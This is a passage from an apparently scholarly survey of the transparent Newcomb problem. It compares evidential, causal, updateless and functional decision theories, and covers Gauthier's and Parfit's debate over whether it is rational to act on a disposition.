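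Neutra remembers what happened last week, and Evidentia doesn't know. Like the friend behind the glass, Neutra has the same goal and better information. She asks Evidentia not to fire and, when that fails, tries to tell her what happened. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears and sings, because either answer would convince her that another shock was pointless, and she would put the gun away. The device would then have foreseen that she would refrain, and Neutra would have suffered the twenty shocks.

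If a small extra punishment were the only way to keep Neutra from revealing what happened, then according to EDT, Evidentia should inflict it. Elga makes this point in a note and credits it to Wells and a 2019 manuscript by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow.

Then an administrator comes in to say that the device scanned the wrong person, and that Neutra must decide whether to shock Evidentia. Evidentia agrees that a kind and rational Neutra would shock her. But she remembers her own week, so she knows that a shock now can only add to her total. She therefore hopes that Neutra will be irrational or unkind.

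Elga doesn't conclude that EDT is false. In an earlier scene, Professor Causey, who follows CDT, walks along a corridor sticking his finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet predicts whether he will touch it. If it predicts that he will, it gives him a shock if he does and a worse one if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't, it plays a pleasant melody if he does and otherwise does nothing. He is better off touching the outlet in either case, so he touches every one and gets a shock every time. The cats and first-year students who leave the outlets alone are unharmed.

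The two scenes have the same structure, and in each the professor follows a theory that many decision theorists accept. Elga suspects that people who find both professors ridiculous have misjudged at least one of them, perhaps because they don't fully believe that the device on the ceiling is a predictor rather than a smoke detector. So the scene with the stun gun is weaker evidence against EDT than it first seems. But EDT still faces the simpler objection from Viewcomb, that a follower of EDT will pay to avoid information that she expects to use correctly.

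### A version with a fair coin

In Viewcomb, followers of EDT end up richer on average than followers of CDT, even after paying the fee, so their refusal to look is easier to excuse. Wells therefore designed another case, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which refusing to look leaves them poorer.

A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. There is nothing else to be said for buying it. A predictor forecasts which she will do, and then sets a light according to this table:

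| | Predictor expects her to take it for free | Predictor expects her to buy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheque in the box | Light on | Toss a coin for the light |
| Bill in the box | Toss a coin for the light | Light off |

She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose she looks, follows EDT and thinks that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she buys the box, the predictor must have expected that, and the light can then be on only if the box holds the cheque. Buying is therefore worth a certain $3,000. Taking the box for free is worth about $2,667, because there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill. If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it certainly holds the bill, and she loses $4,000. If she buys it, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the cheque, and her expected loss is about $3,667. EDT therefore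 tells her to buy whether the light is on or off.

Before she looks, the same agent prefers not to buy, because the coin was fair and buying would only cost her $3,000. She foresees that she will buy if she looks, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 a round on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 a round on average.

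Both agents are equally likely to get the cheque, so the follower of EDT can't blame her losses on a predictor that favours the other agent. Wells thinks this refutes EDT, at least for agents who can't bind themselves in advance.

Arntzenius had already proposed a case in which information hurts a follower of EDT. A baseball fan is sure that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox in nine games out of ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she is told she will win, she prefers the Red Sox bet because it wins $2 instead of $1. If she is told she will lose, she prefers it because it loses $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses 70 cents a game on average. If she ignored the announcements and always bet on the Yankees, she would gain 70 cents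 a game on average. Wells calls the argument ingenious but agrees with critics that it is subtly unsound, which is one reason he looked for another.

### How evidentialists answer

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed replies that Wells has not described a decision problem in which followers of EDT have the same opportunities as followers of CDT and still end up poorer. He says the story of the coin and the light could describe any of four problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. To save the argument, Wells would need to defend a reading that Ahmed left out or show that Ahmed misjudged one of the four.

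Even if Ahmed is right about the winnings, the objection from Viewcomb remains. Nobody claims that the follower of EDT ends up poorer than the follower of CDT in that case, only that she pays to stay ignorant. An evidentialist can accept this and deny that it is a fault. She judges each act by what it indicates, given what she knows at the time, and looking into the box changes what two-boxing indicates. If she expects to act on different evidence later, and dislikes what that act would indicate given what she knows now, she can consistently pay to avoid seeing that evidence.

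She can say something similar about the friend behind the glass. People normally defer to a better-informed adviser because his advice reflects some of what he knows. This friend would say "take both" whatever he saw, so she learns nothing about the box from his advice. Elga mentions a related reply on Evidentia's behalf. Everyone agrees that she shouldn't fire if she knows what happened last week, but she doesn't know, and the audience finds this hard to remember because it sees the scene from Neutra's point of view.

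The reply explains why the friend's advice doesn't change the chooser's mind, but it doesn't show that she is right to ignore it. The two-boxer argues that she doesn't need a clue from the friend, because she already knows what she would think best if she had every clue.

Another defence, the "tickle" defence, would remove the conflict altogether. It holds that whatever the predictor detects in a chooser also shows up in her own beliefs and desires, where she can notice it. Once she has, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends taking both boxes even when the large box is closed. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Simon Huttegger argues that an adequate account of deliberation allows this to happen, though he calls his proposal modest.

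If the defence works, the follower of EDT will two-box whether or not she looks, and has no reason to pay to avoid looking. But she will also no longer usually find a million dollars in the closed box, and many people were attracted to EDT because its followers usually would.

### The verdict on those who would take one box

Few philosophers have defended two-boxing in front of a full box at any length, because followers of causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) already agree on it. Arntzenius uses the transparent case to answer the evidentialists' "why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT. He imagines a predictor that rewards people who "insanely" take only the large box after seeing what is in both. Followers of CDT and EDT will always find the large box empty and take both, while the insane will find it full and leave with more money. Everyone can foresee this, and Arntzenius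 thinks it hardly shows that the insane are more rational.

This argument works well against an evidentialist. She would also take both boxes in the transparent case, so if being poorer shows that CDT is irrational in the opaque case, it shows the same about her own theory in the transparent one. Calling it "insane" to leave the $1,000 beside a visible million is not an argument against someone who really would do so.

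Wells uses the same word, and supports it with the example of a person who sees that the large box is empty and still takes only that box. He says everyone agrees that this would be a mistake. But under the full-box rule, the predictor considers only what an agent would do if she saw the million, so she can win it without making that mistake. Spencer and Wells give the two-boxer's real case against an agent who takes only the full box, which is that she knows what both acts will pay and chooses the one that pays less.

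## The case for taking one box: choosing a policy instead of an act

Two-boxers compare the two acts open to a chooser who can see the million, and find that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. One-boxers accept the arithmetic but deny that she should be comparing acts. In their view, she is choosing a policy for what to do when she sees a full box, and the predictor worked out that policy before she arrived.

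Three theories develop this idea: timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). They grew out of one another between 2009 and 2017, mostly on internet forums. All three recommend one-boxing in the transparent problem, but they differ in how they account for the agent seeing the money.

The usual version of the problem comes from a book by Gary Drescher, who also took part in the early discussions and proposed a "metacircular" decision theory. A post written in reply, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, considers an agent that works out what each possible act would imply about the world, including the agent itself, and picks the act with the best implications. Yudkowsky and Soares count Drescher's book among the forerunners of FDT.

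### Timeless decision theory

Any such theory must answer a question Nozick put to one-boxers. Why do they reject dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem but accept it in cases like that of the man who doesn't know which of two men is his father? *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) takes up the question with an invented example. In one study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, against 10% of people who don't. A second study traces the difference to a gene that makes people both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die, compared with 8% and 11% among everyone else. Chewing gum is evidence of having the gene, but it offers some protection with or without it, so the sensible choice is to chew.

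Yudkowsky separates the two cases by asking what a follower of CDT would bind herself to do in advance. Before the predictor examines her, she would irrevocably resolve to one-box, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill the large box. She would see no point in resolving to give up gum, because the gene, unlike the prediction, doesn't depend on how she will decide.

TDT represents this dependence in a causal diagram. It treats the agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation, gives that output its own variable, and draws arrows from it to both her act and the prediction. When she considers two-boxing, she therefore supposes that the computation outputs "two-box" and that the prediction changes to match. She one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and chews the gum.

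TDT also lets the agent update on what she sees, but it still recommends one-boxing when the million is visible. She uses the observation to learn about her situation, then supposes a different output and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the prediction. If the output had been "take both", the large box would have been empty, so she leaves the $1,000. TDT would recommend two-boxing if she kept the box full while supposing a different output.

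The observation can still affect the result, because it is evidence about whether the predictor made a mistake. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If a chooser gave herself an even chance of one-boxing and then sees the million, she can be 99% confident that the predictor was right about her, and one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. But if she was almost certain that she would take both boxes, a full box suggests that the predictor was wrong. If she assumes it would also be wrong if she one-boxed, she expects one-boxing to mean an empty box, so she prefers to take both. Her preference changes at a prior probability of one-boxing of about 1%.

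### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) removed the updating. The post, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, opens by saying there seems little hope of TDT appearing in print soon, and doesn't yet use the name "updateless".

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a computer program S. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. To choose, it works out what would follow from returning each possible Y. Any other program that runs S on X, or runs a different subroutine with the same outputs as S, would receive the same Y. The program picks the output with the best consequences across all the worlds it cares about, weighted by their probability. It never uses what it has seen to set a world's probability to zero.

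The post doesn't discuss transparent boxes, but its method applies to them easily. Under the full-box rule, the predictor runs S, or a good model of it, on the input "the large box is full". If the output is "one-box", the predictor fills the box, and the real agent sees the million, runs S on the same input and one-boxes. If the output is "two-box", the predictor leaves the box empty, and the real agent never receives that input. S therefore returns "one-box", since only that output leads to the million.

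Dai's own example, counterfactual mugging, is more demanding. An agent starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks her for the $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. An agent who would pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. One who would refuse ends with $100 either way. Dai's program therefore pays, even after the coin has landed heads and it can no longer get the $10,000. A one-boxer in front of a full box, by contrast, still leaves with the million she received because of how she decides.

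An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the program must give the probability that the next ball is red. After one red ball comes out, the program outputs 4/9, because the policy that scores best over all possible orders of drawing is to report the share of red balls remaining. Ordinary updating gives the same answer. The two methods differ when someone's response to an observation affects whether she makes that observation, or what happens if she doesn't.

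Dai's first version chooses one output for the input received. A 2010 revision chooses a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is the utility of that history, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. Before receiving any input, the agent calculates EU(f) for every policy and finds the best one, f\*. When an input X arrives, she does f\*(X).

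Under the full-box rule, the policy with the highest expected value is to take one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty. A chooser who sees the million follows this policy and takes one box. She never compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, because she ranked the policies by the probabilities she held before looking.

The post *Coherent Care* seems to give different advice. It reports that UDT recommends that a chooser leave the small box even when she sees that the large one is empty. This makes sense under the empty-box and both-cases rules, but under the full-box rule, leaving the small box gains her nothing.

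Choosing a whole policy instead of one response at a time matters under the both-cases rule, where the predictor fills the large box only for people it predicts would one-box whatever they saw. Suppose an agent sees the million but expects that she would take both boxes if the large one were empty. The predictor usually leaves the large box empty for such an agent, however she would respond to a full one. If she chooses only her response to a full box, and doesn't update on having seen the million, one-boxing is worth $10,990 on average and two-boxing $11,000, assuming 99% accuracy. She therefore two-boxes, and similar reasoning supports two-boxing on an empty box. If she chooses both responses together, she can select "always one-box", which is worth $990,000 on average.

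### Functional decision theory and the case of Fiona

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between chooser and predictor *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other, because both results depend on the same sum. If both calculators are pink, that is only a correlation, and replacing one with a green calculator wouldn't change the other's colour. A predictor with an accurate model of someone is like the second calculator. The person's choice and the model's output are results of the same computation, so if the person chose differently, the prediction would be different too.

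FDT has the agent choose the output of her decision procedure, taking into account everything that depends on that output. The paper states CDT and FDT in parallel:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph showing what depends on what, x is what she has observed, and E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome under the stated conditions. The operator "do" sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates only what depends on it. FDT appears on both sides of its own rule because the agent's picture of the world includes a variable for the output of the procedure she is running. She doesn't need to know that output in advance.

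CDT sets the agent's physical act and considers only the possibilities in which she observes x. FDT instead sets the output of her procedure, and uses x only to decide which variable to set.

Fiona, the paper's example of an FDT agent, sees the million, so she considers the variable for her procedure's output on seeing a full box. As before, q is the probability that she would two-box on seeing an empty box. If the predictor never errs, her two suppositions are as follows.

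| Supposed output on seeing a full box | Prediction | Large box | What she does | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | One-box | Full | Takes the large box | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Empty | Takes both with probability q | q × $1,000 |

Since q is at most 1, the second supposition is worth no more than $1,000, and Fiona takes one box. She still takes one box when the predictor is only 99% accurate.

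Fiona is looking at a million dollars. To calculate the second row, she supposes that her procedure's output is "two-box", changes the prediction accordingly, and then changes the contents of the box to match. This last change overrides what she sees. In the resulting scenario she is looking at an empty box, so her response to a full one no longer controls what she does. If she had kept the box full, the second row would have been $1,001,000 and she would have taken both boxes.

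This step is easy to miss because the formula that introduces Fiona's calculation in the paper mistakenly includes the condition that she observes a full box. According to the text, she doesn't condition on observations. The calculation itself omits the condition, which must be left out to reach the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare Fiona's suppositions to notes on scratch paper, which she uses to rank her options and then throws away. She never believes that the box is empty, or that her choice sends a signal into the past. They add that CDT's suppositions can be just as unreal. If the predictor is perfect, a follower of CDT who takes both boxes and finds $1,000 will say that she would have left with nothing if she had one-boxed, even though this would require the predictor to have made a mistake.

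The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He objects that FDT can evaluate an act by looking only at scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. The second row of Fiona's table is an example, because she never takes both boxes with the million in front of her. In ordinary English, "if she took both, she would take both" is trivially true, so Schwarz concludes that the theory cannot be about what would happen if she performed an act. He advises its defenders to say instead that she supposes something about the output of FDT. He is criticizing how they present the theory, but his point clarifies the disagreement. The two-boxer asks what would happen if Fiona took both boxes now, while Fiona works out what would follow from a supposition about FDT's output.

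### What the theory offers the two-boxer

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the dominance argument by claiming that every method of imagining alternatives has its own form of dominance. Two-boxing dominates if one holds the prediction fixed, but not if one lets it change with the output of the agent's procedure. They compare holding the prediction fixed while changing that output to asking what would happen if a working calculator showed 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remained 7336.

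This is a fair answer to someone who treats dominance as a principle both sides accept. It is weaker against Spencer and Wells, who reject causal dominance and rely on the chooser's knowledge of what each act would pay. To answer them, a follower of FDT must say that the chooser should not be guided by the $1,001,000 she would get by taking both boxes, a claim that is much harder to accept when she can see the money.

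FDT has a stronger reply on the value of information, because its followers, unlike the evidentialist in Viewcomb, have no reason to pay not to look. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* illustrates this with a scoundrel who has looked into the closed box and will reveal its contents unless the chooser pays him $500,000. The predictor has filled the box only if it expects her to one-box whatever she observes. The post describes an evidentialist who pays for the scoundrel's silence, one-boxes and leaves with $500,000. A follower of FDT refuses to pay, hears what is in the box, one-boxes anyway and leaves with $1 million.

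FDT also avoids the mistake of acting merely to get better news, though its disregard of observations might seem to invite it. In the paper's "XOR blackmail" case, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and would pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and wouldn't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is good news because it means she has no termites, so EDT tells her to pay.

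Fiona refuses to pay. Supposing that her decision procedure gave a different output changes whether she receives the letter, but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is one in two, agents who would pay lose $500,500 on average and agents who would refuse lose $500,000. In the transparent problem, the same method changes whether the box contains the million, because the predictor filled it by forecasting her decision, whereas no such forecast caused the termites.

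### Which part of the theory does the work

FDT differs from CDT in two ways, which MacDermott and colleagues separate using *mechanised* causal graphs. These graphs have one variable for each event, such as the decision, and another for the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism behind the decision is the agent's decision rule, or policy. In the transparent problem, an arrow runs from the rule to the decision, and a path runs from the rule through the predictor's method to the prediction.

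With U for utility, D for the decision, R for the decision rule and Obs for the observation, the theories calculate:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It is updateless, which means that it chooses a policy (R) instead of an act (D) and doesn't condition on the observation (Obs). It also uses a logical notion of causation, on which changing a function's output changes it everywhere the function runs. A theory can have either feature without the other, so MacDermott and colleagues get six theories.

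The last column of the results below concerns a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with identical source code. Each program can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| Theory | Closed large box | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
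| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

In the transparent column, every updateless theory recommends one box and every other theory recommends two, whichever notion of causation it uses. The predictor examined the agent's decision rule, so the rule physically caused the prediction, and updateless CDT can count the million among the rule's effects. Logical causation does matter for the twins, because physically changing one program's policy would not change the other's.

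An updateless agent chooses a rule instead of an act, and she does so without conditioning on what she sees. The causal version of updatelessness needs both parts to recommend one-boxing. If she chooses a rule but still conditions on seeing the million, every possibility she considers has a full box, and rules that two-box on a full box earn $1,000 more. If she ignores the observation but still chooses an act, she faces the opaque problem, where CDT also favours two-boxing by $1,000.

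The verdict in the row for FDT with updating differs from TDT's, although both theories update and use logical dependence, because they take these steps in a different order. TDT lets the contents change after the agent supposes a new output, whereas FDT with updating considers only cases in which the observation remains true.

This analysis shows which calculation produces one-boxing, but it doesn't show that someone who has seen the million should use it. A causal decision theorist can agree that her decision rule caused the prediction, and reply that the time to change the rule was before the predictor examined it, because changing it now would have no effect on what is in the boxes. The updateless theorist still has to explain why someone who can see the million should choose as though the predictor had not yet examined her rule.

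### Supposing that a function gives a different output

FDT faces a further difficulty that updateless CDT doesn't. A mathematical function's output for a given input could not have been different. If FDT outputs "one-box" when the box is full, then its outputting "two-box" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. An FDT agent must still work out what would follow if FDT did output "two-box". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

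Their formal rule avoids the problem by assuming that Fiona already has the graph G, which shows how changing the function's output would change everything else. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to work out ordinary causal graphs from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for graphs of logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues say FDT has an "epistemic problem", because its followers cannot say even in principle how to find out what they need to know.

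Nobody can randomly assign the value of a mathematical function, but one can apply the other theories through observation or experiment. For EDT, one can watch similar agents and record what they see, do and receive. For CDT, one can randomly assign acts in a way the predictor could not foresee, and for updateless CDT, one can randomly assign decision rules.

Schwarz presses the objection in three ways. The first starts from proofs by contradiction, where mathematicians suppose something false and derive whatever follows. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If Fiona supposes an impossible output and reasons this way, she can conclude that the large box would be empty, that it would hold a million, and that it would contain a round square.

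Schwarz's second worry is that Fiona's probabilities break the laws of probability when she supposes the false output. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the output is false, so she is certain of some premises and also of the opposite of what they entail. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected-utility reasoning from conditions on rational preference, covers FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz replies that the theorem requires suppositions that keep probabilities coherent.

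The third worry is about what else to hold fixed. Suppose FDT recommends one act in this problem and another in a different problem. When Fiona imagines FDT recommending a different act here, should she hold its other recommendation fixed? If not, FDT might recommend an act here because of what a different act would achieve in the other problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. And Fiona doesn't need a general theory. She only needs to know how a predictor's forecast would differ if her procedure gave a different output. People answer such questions fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

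The comparison with the twin prime conjecture is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, so both possibilities are open to them. Fiona, however, can follow the argument for one-boxing and be nearly certain of her own output, so when she considers two-boxing she has to reason about something she believes is false.

*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* has a better example, a program that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture up to ten billion. The conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. There are no exceptions in that range, but it seems plainly true that if there were one, the program would have found it. The post argues that everyone has to explain such conditionals, and that a theory of causation could likewise have been right before anyone had worked out the mathematics. It also concedes that FDT's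 defenders have "a large check to cash".

The example shows that some conditionals about impossible cases make sense, but not how to assign them the probabilities Fiona needs for her calculation. The post's author would be content with a future version of FDT without counterpossibles, as long as it kept the verdicts and most of the reasons for them.

### Which processes run the same function

Even with an account of impossible suppositions, FDT would need a way to determine which parts of the world change with the agent's output. An exact copy of the agent raises no difficulty. Dai also covers subroutines that look different but always return the same output, and ones that match only for some inputs. To work out these relations in practice, Dai gives the agent a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, a placeholder for a solution that nobody has.

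A real predictor is unlikely to run exactly the same algorithm as the agent, and *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* asks what to do if the two algorithms differ slightly or moderately. FDT has no measure of how similar two processes must be before one should imagine them changing together. The post says this is also a problem for anyone who thinks mathematical facts can help explain what people do.

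Under FDT, people in the gum example should ignore the correlation because it comes from a gene, but they should take into account a correlation that comes from an accurate model of how they decide. Suppose, though, that the gene worked by shaping how people reason about decision theory. According to the post, a similar change to a case involving a lesion and smoking would turn it into Newcomb's problem with a gene in the predictor's place. A predictor might also reach 99% accuracy by checking for a gene, without modelling anyone's reasoning. Fiona couldn't tell from its record alone which kind of predictor she faced, and FDT's advice could depend on it.

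Schwarz also argues that linking an agent's choice to the choices of everyone else who follows FDT can make her life worse. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have the child. But he already knows that he exists, just as Fiona already sees the million, and FDT again has the agent consider a possibility that he knows is not actual.

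Schwarz suggests that instead of supposing that FDT gave a different output, which is impossible, the agent could suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes on seeing the million. Such people are possible, so this is an ordinary supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reply that she would still need to imagine the predictors of her actual function changing their forecasts. This reply is much weaker for a predictor that examined the agent herself than for a twin in another room, since the predictor would have examined a different kind of person if she had been one.

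One can therefore defend one-boxing in the transparent problem without solving FDT's hardest technical problem. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Despite his alternative supposition, Schwarz still thinks it is rational to take both boxes, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating theories like FDT as accounts of commitment. On that reading, a chooser who takes the million and leaves the $1,000 is keeping to a plan that was worth having before she saw what was in the boxes.

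## Theories that judge dispositions and plans

People can favour one-boxing without having heard of updateless theories. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. Instead, they argued that committing to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to fill the large box. After some discussion, many agreed that this argument also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent.

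The students were asking what kind of chooser ends up better off. Several philosophers had built theories on that question before FDT. These theories first assess a person's character or plan, then judge her act by whether it fits them.

### Gauthier on promises

David Gauthier developed a theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where his main subject was promises. In the agreements he discusses, each party promises to do something that helps the others more than it hurts her. Everyone gains if they all keep their word, but each would often gain more by breaking hers. Gauthier argues that a rational person should keep her promise even when she could get away with breaking it. He also assumes that a rational person maximises her own expected utility, which seems to favour breaking the promise in such cases.

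Gauthier's argument concerns a person's disposition, or standing tendency to choose in a certain way. If someone is disposed to break promises whenever it pays, others will often notice and leave her out of their agreements. Gauthier argues that people are too "translucent" for her to do best by only seeming trustworthy, as Derek Parfit explains in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Others can read people's intentions, though not perfectly.

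How well others must read her depends on the stakes. Suppose that keeping an agreement costs her $100, and that what the other party does in return is worth $300 to her. He always keeps his word, but he deals only with people he takes to be trustworthy, and he judges character correctly with probability r. Her average gain is then:

If she is trustworthy: r × (300 − 100) = 200r

If she breaks promises: (1 − r) × 300 = 300 − 300r

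Trustworthiness pays better if r is above 60%.

A predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem needs less skill than that. Under the full-box rule, let r be the probability that it correctly forecasts what the chooser would do on seeing the million, and suppose that she takes both boxes if the large one is empty. Her average winnings are:

One-boxing if full: 1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r) = 999,000r + 1,000

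Two-boxing if full: 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

The disposition to one-box is worth more once r is above about 50.03%, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Gauthier holds that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect her choices to yield no less utility than they would if she had any alternative. He also holds that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. Greene quotes his phrase for this view, "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions". Someone who sees the million and leaves the $1,000 is expressing the disposition that got her the million, so by this standard she acts rationally, even though taking both boxes would have paid more.

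This verdict depends on when one assesses the disposition, which Greene points out Gauthier doesn't specify. In a later article, Gauthier generalised his idea to plans, holding that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. Before the predictor examines the agent, the plan with the highest expected utility includes leaving the $1,000 beside a full box, but afterwards the best plan is to take both boxes. Gauthier's proposal therefore supports one-boxing only if the plan is assessed before the prediction.

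### Rational irrationality

Gauthier argues that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit rejects this inference. He thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and that the resulting acts are still irrational.

His main example, which he calls Schelling's Case, involves a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Giving in is dangerous because the robber may still kill the whole family to avoid arrest. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber sees that threats no longer work on him and will soon leave. In the meantime, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

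Gauthier answered that these acts help to convince the robber, so they are good for the man and rational on any view. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The crazy acts now have only bad effects, but they still come from a disposition worth having. Gauthier's theory therefore still implies that they are rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

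A two-boxer can use the manuscript example against someone who leaves the $1,000. If a pill made people one-box when they could see the million, CDT would recommend taking it before the predictor's examination. CDT would also recommend an irrevocable resolution to one-box. But it doesn't follow that leaving the $1,000 is rational, just as it doesn't follow that burning the manuscripts is rational.

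But the two cases differ in a way that helps Gauthier. The robber leaves because threats don't work on the man, and he would leave whether or not the man burned anything. The predictor fills the box only because it expects the chooser to leave the $1,000, so the act that looks irrational is the one the disposition is meant to produce.

Gauthier relied on a similar connection when he wrote about nuclear deterrence. David Lewis had held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack and yet irrational to retaliate. Gauthier replied that people who accept a deterrent policy "cannot consistently reject the actions" it requires. According to Parfit, such a policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and the acts are unwelcome side effects. One can want it to be true that the acts will happen and still think them irrational. On this view, the chooser's disposition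 got her the million, and leaving the $1,000 is an unfortunate result of that disposition.

Gauthier also argued that people would be better off if they accepted his theory of rationality. His original argument started from the standard theory, on which an act is rational if it maximises the expected benefit to the agent. Since believing Gauthier's theory would benefit her, it is rational on the standard theory for her to believe it, and he concluded that his theory was true. Parfit reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because they conflict. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs are rational according to it.

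Gauthier later stopped using the standard theory as a premise, but Parfit thinks Gauthier's argument still treats a useful belief as though it were true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless his name is Bertie and he is wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false.

This bears on a common argument for one-boxing. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a reader who used to think Newcomb's problem showed that it was sometimes beneficial to be irrational. He changed his mind when he asked which decision theory, rather than which decision, would lead to the greatest payoff. If Parfit is right, he has learned only which theory it would be useful to follow, and he needs a further reason to think its advice is rational.

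### The bomb and the coconut

Another of Parfit's examples led Gauthier to change his theory. Two people live on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other her slave. He protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and she can see that he has. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. If he ignores this threat, as he is now disposed to do, they will both die.

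Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. Parfit sets out this position and two possible replacements for it:

- **(A)** It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed that this would make one's life go better.
- **(B)** It is rational if one has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make one's life go better.
- **(C)** It is rational if one has reason to believe that having the disposition is making one's life go better now.

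Gauthier moved from (A) to (B), which allows the man to hand over the coconut once he sees that acting on his disposition is about to get him killed. Parfit replied by supposing that the same disposition had saved the man's life some time before. In that case acquiring it did make his life go better, so (B) still implies that he should die rather than hand over a coconut, a result that only (C) avoids.

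When the box is full, (A) supports one-boxing, and so does (B), since the chooser can see the million dollars that her disposition brought her. But (C) supports two-boxing, because the predictor has already acted and her disposition can now only cost her $1,000.

If Gauthier had adopted (C), he would also have had to give up his conclusion about promises. Being trustworthy helps people when they are negotiating an agreement, but it may not help them when they have to keep it. Under (C), someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly, with no new agreement in prospect, should break it.

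Parfit has another argument against (B). The man on the island would benefit from being someone who loses his dispositions whenever they become disastrous, so by Gauthier's own standard he should act on *that* disposition and give up the coconut. The argument doesn't apply to the transparent Newcomb problem. If a chooser would lose her disposition to one-box as soon as she saw the million, the predictor would probably foresee it and leave the box empty. Gauthier similarly said that a man on the island who made exceptions might have had less protection from the start.

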